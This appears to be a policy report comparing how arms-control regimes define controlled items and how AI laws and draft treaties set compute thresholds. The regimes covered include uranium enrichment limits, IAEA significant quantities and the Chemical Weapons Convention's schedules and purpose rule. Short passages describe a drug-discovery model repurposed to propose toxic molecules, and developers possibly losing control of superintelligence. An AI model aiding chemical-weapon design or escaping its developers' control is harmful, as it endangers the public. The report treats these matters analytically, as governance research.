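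Cosgrove and Read want regulators to weigh the risks of HALEU against its benefits when setting the enrichment limit. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need uranium enriched to more than 12 percent. A lower limit would rule them out or push their designers towards plutonium, which might be worse for non-proliferation. It would also make some small high-temperature reactors unviable. Kemp and colleagues had written that many designs could go ahead "with only modest economic consequences", citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors.

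Cosgrove and Read make the stronger argument about cost, because that workshop covered only a niche of the industry. The argument about feasibility is harder to judge. They concede that nobody can quantify the difficulty without classified information, and they support the call for an official study, but not the assumption that it should result in lowering the limit.

In its reply to the article, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected to how the change would be made. It argued that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that any new definition of weapons-usable material should come from international talks that include the IAEA. Kemp and two of his co-authors wrote in response in early 2025 that the existing standards date from a time when quantities were small, and that each state is responsible for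 its own nuclear security (Maize, *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*).

Sixty years of safe use of HALEU in small research reactors is weak evidence about power reactors that each hold tonnes of it. A single state can also guard its own HALEU more strictly without other states' agreement. But if it alone changes the meaning of "direct-use", inspectors and governments will be working with two definitions, which a treaty definition is supposed to prevent.

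The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons programme, announced in January 2025 that it was finalising plans to commission a study from the US National Academies. NNSA head Jill Hruby listed four factors that matter for the risk (NNSA 2025): reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel. The 20 percent line takes only enrichment into account.

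Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a co-author of the 2024 article, brought the 1977 cable into the debate after it was declassified. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he used it to argue for an urgent international review of small reactors that need HALEU. The cable is good evidence that American officials once doubted the 20 percent line, but it does little to show where the line should be, since no formal study supported the alternative.

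Under security rules, HALEU never reaches Category I, the strictest category for nuclear material, however much of it a site holds. Lyman's other contribution that year, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), proposes protecting HALEU like Category I material once it contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, which is about 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment. The proposal would leave the enrichment line where it is and bring back Hafstad's idea of judging enrichment and quantity together.

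The industry is investing on the basis of the existing limit, and every reactor and plant designed for 19.75 percent enrichment makes a lower limit more expensive to adopt. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus HEU to make HALEU for companies. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the US Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity.

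Fusion engineers face a similar decision, with most of the investment still to come. Many planned fusion reactors would use enriched lithium to produce tritium, one of their fuels, but highly enriched lithium could also be used in weapons. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) proposes looking for an enrichment level that produces enough tritium but is clearly below what a weapon would need. Lighter controls below such a cut-off could let companies sell reactors in more countries, though each reactor would perform somewhat less well. Nobody has settled the cut-off, and according to the paper, reactor designs could differ greatly depending on whether it is 20 or 60 percent.

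### Are the significant quantities too high?

The SQs for plutonium and HEU have drawn criticism for decades. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called them "technically indefensible" and urged the IAEA to cut them about eightfold. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Official American thresholds were also lower than the IAEA's:

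| Threshold | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA, one SQ | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Department of Energy equivalent, according to Moore | 4 kg | not given |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest security rules in 1995 | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Proposal by Cochran and Paine | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lower figures do not prove the IAEA wrong, because the two sets of numbers serve different purposes. The Commission's threshold determines when companies must guard their material most heavily, and a regulator can reasonably require that at amounts well below what a thief would need for a weapon.

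Cochran and Paine mainly dispute the engineering assumptions. The IAEA had acknowledged that a highly skilled designer could use less material, but treated this as applying only to states with nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers already had the techniques by the early 1950s, and that much of the key information had since become public. Germany and Japan, both subject to inspection, were as technically advanced as many nuclear powers.

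They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, which raises the SQ. A state could recover much of the lost material, and could take small amounts from several plants at once. For both reasons, they argued that the threshold should be below the amount needed for one weapon.

One of their examples shows how a lower SQ would disrupt plant operations. In a hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel, 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the equipment each year. The operators can measure this residue to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. After five years it reaches 7.5 kg, close to the present SQ. If the SQ were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down for cleaning and a full count.

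The practical limits of inspection have been part of the argument from the start. According to the 1977 cable, the IAEA should not redefine its goals merely because inspectors could not yet meet them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff answered that any goal should be achievable by some foreseeable means. They doubted that inspectors could meet even the 8 kg goal in a country with a large plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel.

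In Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* in 2021, an IAEA spokesman defended the agency by saying that its methods can detect the diversion of less than one SQ, although the values have not changed. In the same article Henry Sokolski, who heads a non-proliferation group in Washington, said that lower values would mean more frequent inspections. These would be expensive, and several states already resent existing inspections. Moore thinks the gap between the SQs and the material needed for a weapon is arguably a "hole" in the system. He wants the IAEA's members to keep reviewing the risk of leaving the values as they are.

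The critics are persuasive on the engineering. If the SQ is meant to be the amount at which a weapon becomes possible, 8 kg of plutonium is too high, and the American government's own figure of 4 kg supports them. Whether the IAEA should adopt 1 kg also depends on how much the extra inspections would improve security, and on whether governments would pay for them and let the inspectors in.

### How fixed is the definition?

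Better weapon design can reduce the amount of material needed, so an SQ can become partly outdated. Physics limits this reduction, because uranium metal needs a minimum enrichment to sustain a chain reaction, however skilled the designer. The decline in the amount needed also appears to have happened early. Cochran wanted an eightfold cut for plutonium in 1995 and still wanted one in 2021, when he told Al Jazeera that the values had been obsolete "for 70 years or so". Better training methods likewise reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability, but that decline is continuing.

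More recently, the skill to design weapons has become more common. Kemp and colleagues note that computer tools useful for weapon design have spread around the world. That gives governments a reason to guard the material more closely, but it doesn't change what the material is made of.

Enrichment has also become easier. In 1977 the main method was gaseous diffusion, which required enormous plants and a lot of electricity. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* that only a handful of large, developed countries could take this route to a weapon, and that such plants could not be hidden. Gas centrifuges do the same work with far less power and floor space, and Cochran's paper describes them as much harder to detect.

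A stock of LEU is therefore more dangerous in a state with good centrifuges than in one without them. This weakens the case for counting the uranium-235 in LEU at a third of the weight given to that in HEU. Inspectors may also need to visit more often. They do not need a new definition of the material, because uranium at 19.75 percent has the same composition whether it came from a diffusion plant or a centrifuge.

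## Does the Chemical Weapons Convention ban molecules or purposes?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on toxic chemicals depends on their purpose. A waterworks may keep a tank of chlorine, but the same tank would be a chemical weapon if its owner meant to release the gas over a town. Uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, by contrast, counts as low-enriched regardless of who owns it or what they plan to do with it. The Convention also lists particular molecules in three schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and where the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors.

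### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The definition sets no minimum toxicity and names no specific molecules, so on its own it would cover bleach, most pesticides and many medicines.

The definition of a chemical weapon is narrower. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same applies to a precursor, a chemical that takes part in a reaction at any stage of making a toxic one. This rule is the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

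- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as a rocket fuel that happens to be poisonous;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Inspectors can check whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose. Suppose a state says it keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks. A few hundred grams might fit that explanation, but fifty tonnes would not, even if inspectors found no written order to attack.

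Another clause in Article II does not depend on intent. It covers plants equipped for the final stage of making a chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country concerned. Such a plant is a chemical weapons production facility even if the chemical is on no list, unless the plant's capacity is below 1 tonne or another exemption applies. An inspector has to establish what the chemical can be used for, which is easier than establishing what the owner intended. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, according to the U.S. government's analysis of the chemical treaty.

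The general purpose criterion covers chlorine even though chlorine is on none of the schedules, because any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to cause harm. OPCW investigators reported that someone had used chlorine as a chemical weapon in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. Russia called their report a distortion, according to *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie for the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental groups. The dispute was about what had happened in Douma.

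### The three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what states should consider when they place a chemical on a schedule. One criterion for all three schedules is whether the chemical has toxicity and other properties that enable its use as a weapon, but the guidelines say "would" enable for Schedule 1, "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3.

| Schedule | Examples | Commercial use |
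| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustards, ricin | Little or no permitted use |
| 2 | BZ, amiton, many precursors | Not made in large commercial quantities |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, bulk precursors | May be made in large commercial quantities |

The annex's criteria for listing a chemical are factors to weigh, and it sets no lethal dose at which a chemical moves from one schedule to another. A history of use as a weapon counts towards listing in Schedule 1, as does a structure closely related to that of a chemical already listed there. Precursors are judged by how important they are in making other listed chemicals.

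UK government guidance (2016) describes the Convention's schedules as roughly based on both commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because industry makes it in bulk, and a rule strict enough for sarin would be unworkable for it.

The Verification Annex in the OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows a state to hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than 1 tonne in total. The state may also acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, which the state declares and the OPCW inspects. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration and inspection.

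For other chemicals, a plant's duties depend on how much it handles in a year. Two UK government guides, both titled *Chemical Weapons Convention*, give the declaration thresholds for listed chemicals, one for Schedule 2 (2025) and the other for Schedule 3. India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) gives the inspection thresholds in *Thresholds*, and its guidance covers the declaration of unlisted chemicals.

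| Chemical | Declaration above | Inspection possible above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BZ (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors on Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

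The ban still applies to quantities below these thresholds, which are exempt only from paperwork. Five kilograms of a Schedule 3 chemical would be a chemical weapon if someone held it to poison people.

The two bottom rows apply regardless of how dangerous any particular product is. The UK guidance of 2016 explains that plants making unlisted organic chemicals are relevant because their production capabilities are versatile, so a plant that makes a harmless product today could make something else later. These rows are the Convention's closest equivalent to a compute threshold for AI, because both use the scale of an activity to decide what to examine, without establishing that the product is dangerous.

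### One molecule or a whole family

Some entries name a single substance. Phosgene, for example, is listed with its Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) number, 75-44-5, which is unique to that substance. Other entries define a family of chemicals by a fixed structure with variable parts.

One Schedule 2 entry covers a family of amino alcohols. Two positions in the molecule can each hold one of four small groups of carbon and hydrogen atoms: methyl, ethyl, normal propyl or isopropyl. This gives ten combinations, four with the same group in both positions and six with different groups. Every combination counts as listed unless the annex explicitly exempts it. The annex exempts the ones with two methyl groups or two ethyl groups, both of which industry uses widely, so the entry covers the other eight, along with certain salts.

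Another Schedule 2 entry covers any chemical outside Schedule 1 that has a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms. The rest of the molecule can be almost anything, so nobody can list every chemical the entry covers. The entry exempts one chemical by name, the insecticide fonofos.

Once chemists know a molecule's structure, they can compare it with a schedule entry and decide whether the molecule belongs. They do not need to know its toxicity, its owner or its Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry number. When member states added two families to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) listed "No known CAS Number" for the example in each. CAS had assigned numbers to the examples by the time the OPCW published its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019)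 a month later.

Companies still need help recognising which of their chemicals the schedules cover. The OPCW's handbook identifies individual scheduled chemicals. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, regular revisions add new ones that states declare.

A chemical is easy to classify once its structure is known, but finding the structure of an unknown sample can be hard. Analysts measure the sample's spectrum, a pattern produced by an instrument such as a mass spectrometer, and compare it with a library of known substances. These libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, describes AI models that predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure. Analysts can then compare a sample's spectrum with predictions for chemicals that no laboratory has measured.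 This makes family definitions more useful to inspectors, since a family can include many molecules missing from the libraries.

### What structural lists get wrong

The criteria for Schedule 1 use structure as a proxy for danger by allowing states to list a chemical because it resembles one already there and "can be expected to have" comparable properties. This is sensible because testing every member of a large family of related chemicals would be impossible. But small changes to a molecule can alter its effects on the body, so a family can include chemicals that are much less toxic than the one that prompted the listing. It can also include chemicals that are important to legitimate businesses. Named exemptions solve this only for chemicals that someone has thought to exempt.

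Strict rules can also hinder legitimate work with dangerous chemicals. Saxitoxin, a natural poison found in some shellfish, is on Schedule 1, and states had to give the OPCW 30 days' notice before any transfer to another country. From October 1999, a change to the Verification Annex kept saxitoxin on the schedule but waived the waiting period for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes.

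Lists can also miss dangerous chemicals. On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. OPCW analysts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which belonged to a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks and was not on any of the Convention's schedules at the time.

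The attack was nevertheless illegal under the Convention, because the general purpose criterion already made the poison a chemical weapon. The gap was in verification, because a facility making a few kilograms of an unlisted nerve agent falls far below the 30-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals and so would not face routine inspection. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, but it needs some suspicion to know where to send inspectors.

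The purpose rule therefore makes it illegal for a state to hold any agent as a weapon, even one missing from the schedules. The incomplete list is still a practical problem, because if a state secretly holds an unlisted agent, other states are less likely to find out than if the agent were on Schedule 1. States must declare even small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals held for defensive research, and the Convention limits the total each state may hold.

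### How the list changed after Salisbury

An amendment to the main text of the Convention must pass at a special conference with no state voting against it, and then be ratified by every state that voted for it. The schedules are easier to change. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then makes a recommendation, which becomes the decision if no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session.

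The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new families for Schedule 1. Russia followed with a proposal for five. Both included the Salisbury chemical. The official decisions and Guthrie's reports give the dates:

| Step | Time allowed | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
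| Council decision | 90 days | Recommended, 14 January 2019 | Not adopted, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | 90 days | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Next session | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted as modified, 27 November 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Many governments accepted four of Russia's families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria. Russia consulted the three other sponsors and submitted a modified text in September 2019, which the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reproduces. According to the CWC Coalition, no delegation wished to speak at the final session, and the conference adopted both proposals in a few seconds, to applause. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) reported that this was the first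 time states had updated the list.

One of Russia's entries allowed only methyl or ethyl groups in its variable positions, while the corresponding entry in the other proposal allowed groups with up to ten carbon atoms. The chemicals that Russia had named in two of its entries fell inside the other proposal's broader families, so the consolidated schedule lists them there as examples. A broad entry makes it harder to escape the list by changing one part of a molecule, but it also covers more chemicals that nobody has tested or perhaps even made.

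The change took effect 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. That is slow for a response to a known poison, but quick for a treaty with 193 members. Without Russia's objection, the first proposal would have gained approval in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect in about October, roughly eight months earlier. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that the changes would bind every member without a new ratification. This feature could also help a treaty with thresholds for AI.

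Novichok attacks were illegal before the chemicals were listed. In practice, listing affected declarations, inspections, transfers and permitted quantities. An OPCW note (2020) explained that Schedule 1's existing declaration rules now applied to the newly listed chemicals and to the facilities that handle them.

### The 2021 decision on aerosols

Two years later, member states tightened the Convention without adding any chemical to a list. The question was whether police could release aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as some anaesthetics. The Convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, so a government could argue that using these ones to end a siege was lawful.

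The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin when used as an aerosol. The cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and a dose large enough to work quickly on everyone can kill some of them. The advisers also noted cases where police use had caused permanent harm and death. Riot control agents such as tear gas differ because their effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

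On 1 December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties decided that aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) notes that the decision does not address other permitted purposes. A hospital can therefore keep using an anaesthetic that police may not use as an aerosol for law enforcement.

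Australia, Switzerland and the United States had initiated the decision, which had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). The U.S. State Department says the vote was 85 to 10 and that the effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision does not specify which chemicals it bans. He told the Russian state agency TASS that there are about 10,000 such substances, used in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas.

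Shulgin had a point about certainty, because police forces and manufacturers can apply a list more easily than a description of how chemicals affect the body. But his figure of 10,000 substances is also a good argument against a list, because restricting them all would burden their civilian users, while the decision restricts only one way of using them.

### What AI does to chemical lists

AI tools for chemistry can propose new molecules with chosen properties and suggest ways to make them. The OPCW's scientific advisers spent 2025 studying what these tools mean for the Convention. In their 2026 report, they warn that thousands of chemicals similar to known warfare agents may be comparably lethal but fall outside current controls. They also warn that new production routes could use unlisted precursors, leaving "blind spots" in verification.

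In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxicity. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known agents. These were only predictions, and designing a molecule is far from making a weapon. The result still matters for the Convention's lists of chemicals, because software can propose chemicals far faster than 193 governments can agree to add one.

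The advisers recommend that the OPCW use similar tools to map the chemicals around known agents and identify threats early, which would help states decide what to list next. Their other proposals deal with behaviour rather than molecules. The advisers suggest a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse of AI, such as unusual queries on chemistry platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". Their safeguards for companies that sell such tools include checking a customer's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and purpose.

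These measures apply the general purpose criterion within the software, but they work only where someone controls access. According to the report, some tools are open-source and run on the user's own computer, where no vendor sees the queries. The report also states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

### Could a purpose rule cover AI models?

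A treaty could ban any AI model that someone develops or keeps in order to design chemical weapons or commit another prohibited act. Like other definitions by purpose, this rule would cover new kinds of models without an amendment, whatever their size or training method.

A stored nerve agent has no aims, and apart from accidents it harms people only when somebody decides to use it, so a rule about the holder's intention deals with most of the danger. If an AI model could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, its developer could truthfully declare a peaceful purpose and the model would be just as dangerous. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to prevent superintelligence even if its developers hope to cure diseases, because they could lose control of it.

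A model's purpose is also easier to change than a chemical stock's. Urbina and colleagues turned a tool for finding medicines into one for finding poisons by changing its settings. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the copy for a different purpose, and the original developer may never find out.

The Convention's requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose might catch more if it were applied to AI models. A company that says it is building a weather model should not need one that can also write software and plan cyberattacks. Inspectors could compare the stated purpose with the training data, the amount of computation and the test results. This would work well for narrow purposes but badly for a general assistant, because almost any additional ability is useful to an assistant. Nobody can say how much intelligence is enough for such a product, whereas chemists can estimate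 how much nerve agent a laboratory needs to test protective equipment.

A ban on items with no peaceful use would not help much with AI models either. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use, whereas a highly capable AI model would have many permitted uses. In that respect it resembles a Schedule 3 chemical, which industry needs in large quantities. The Convention relies on declarations and inspections for Schedule 3 chemicals.

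The 2021 decision is a more promising precedent. Police who release an anaesthetic into a building may want to save the people inside, but the member states ruled out the practice because it was too dangerous whatever the intention. States could likewise agree that developing superintelligence is not a permitted purpose, however good the developer's motives.

They would then have to define what they had ruled out. The 2021 decision could refer to a chemical's effect on the nervous system, which doctors can observe, and to its release as an aerosol. But an AI developer could agree that superintelligence is forbidden and deny that its next model is close to it. Inspectors would need something they could measure to settle that disagreement before the model exists.

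## How do laws and draft treaties define an AI model today?

Laws in Europe and California, and researchers' draft treaties against superintelligence, all set thresholds in training compute. These range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100,000. They differ partly because the consequences of exceeding them differ. In California the developer has to publish safety documents, whereas under the draft treaties the training run itself could be illegal.

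### The two tiers of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets companies offer general-purpose AI models but places duties on them, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Companies may also offer models that present "systemic risk", but they must then evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity as well.

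The Act defines a general-purpose model by its performance, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company cannot tell from those words whether its own model qualifies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that listing the qualifying tasks was not feasible. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead offer an indicative test, under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

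This test can be wrong in both directions, so the guidelines allow exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

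One of the Act's recitals, its explanatory passages, associates generality with models of at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network (mostly weights). To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it tenfold, to 10²³, after deciding that several of its original examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The higher threshold still applied in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

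According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

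The threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers allocate chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. A developer can then argue that its model will not be among the most advanced, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, but it cannot argue that safeguards make a highly capable model harmless. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

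The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities" (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)). This is legally accurate, but in practice a developer begins by counting operations. The two measures can also diverge, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, while 10²⁵ stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The text as amended in July 2026 still uses 10²⁵.

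### American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies to "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for generality of output, made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Because the law counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), a developer cannot avoid it by switching number formats. The total also includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model.

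Only the last of those conditions separates a frontier model from hundreds of ordinary ones, and unlike the EU's presumption, it does not refer to capability. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature acknowledged this gap, warning that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

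MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, set thresholds in both dollars and compute. A dollar threshold corresponds to a fixed amount of compute only while prices stay the same. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which implies about 100 million dollars for 10²⁶ at the same prices. If a law covers only models that exceed both thresholds, cheaper chips could eventually let a developer train a model far above the compute threshold without exceeding the dollar threshold, and the law would not apply.

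At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Drafters can use a separate threshold like this to set a stricter limit for one particular danger without burdening other developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

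The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, also from January 2025, came closest to treating a model as nuclear law treats uranium. It added the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the American list of export-controlled items, so a company would need a licence to send them to many countries. The rule exempted models whose weights the developer had already published. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

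### What the draft treaties prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition matches the danger exactly, but inspectors could not apply it. If a model seemed to fall short, they could not be sure they had seen the most it could do, and the only conclusive proof that a model met the definition would be the destruction of humanity.

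When a developer exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that it aimed to create superintelligence. The developer would be in breach even if it sincerely believed that its next model was nowhere near superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to decide whether that belief was correct.

The limits themselves are in FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴, the draft prohibits training.
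- Above 10²³, it prohibits post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

A body of technical experts could authorise exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

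The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many have open weights, so anyone can download them. MIRI accepts that states could not stop people from using these models, but thinks states could prevent large modifications.

MIRI also defines AI itself broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. It concedes that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. But a treaty that covered only today's machine learning might encourage researchers to develop methods it didn't cover. SALT II's negotiators had the same worry about future bombers.

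A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It uses the same definition of superintelligence and the same numbers as the MIRI agreement. The two drafts differ mainly in who applies them. In the MIRI agreement, a council initially made up of the United States and China runs the system, and either country can veto a change. The book's treaty creates an agency of all member states with a 15-seat council. Under this treaty, a monitored training run is also approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it has asked for more time.

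An earlier draft treaty, for a global compute cap, defines superintelligence more conventionally, as AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. It prohibits superintelligence and human-level AI, however little compute they need. It also bans any system above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates those above 10²¹ FLOP. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw the dozens of existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the two later drafts would not.

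| | MIRI agreement | Book's treaty | Compute cap treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence is AI that | could destroy humanity | could destroy humanity | exceeds people in most or all domains |
| Ban above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Separate ban on post-training above | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | none |
| Oversight from | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | use allowed | use allowed | use banned |

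### Why the drafters chose FLOP

The compute cap treaty describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies for capability, which MIRI would prefer to limit directly. MIRI chose to limit compute, measured in FLOP, because developers can calculate how much a planned run will use and so are unlikely to cross a threshold by accident.

MIRI gives three further reasons, adapted from a list by other researchers. Compute correlates reasonably well with capability, especially if the treaty also slows the improvement of training methods. Outsiders can verify compute use by monitoring the chips. Compute also reflects the resources a developer has to commit. The agreement's commentary adds that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, citing the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The quarrel over "heavy" missiles under SALT I supports that argument.

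None of these reasons shows where the limit should be. MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a model with any other dangerous capability.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves as developers use more compute to train it. MIRI points out that these formulas predict the model's average error when it guesses the next piece of a text, so someone would still have to establish what a given error means for an ability such as designing a weapon. MIRI adds that the formulas assume training methods and data quality stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

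MIRI therefore argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because that was slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI still calls adopting the limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

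The evidence for that gamble is fairly good for the methods of 2025. By then, developers had trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none was a superintelligence. This supports the claim that 10²⁴ was safe, but it does not show how much higher the limit could have been. The fog argument does not single out a number either, since it would justify 10²³ just as well.

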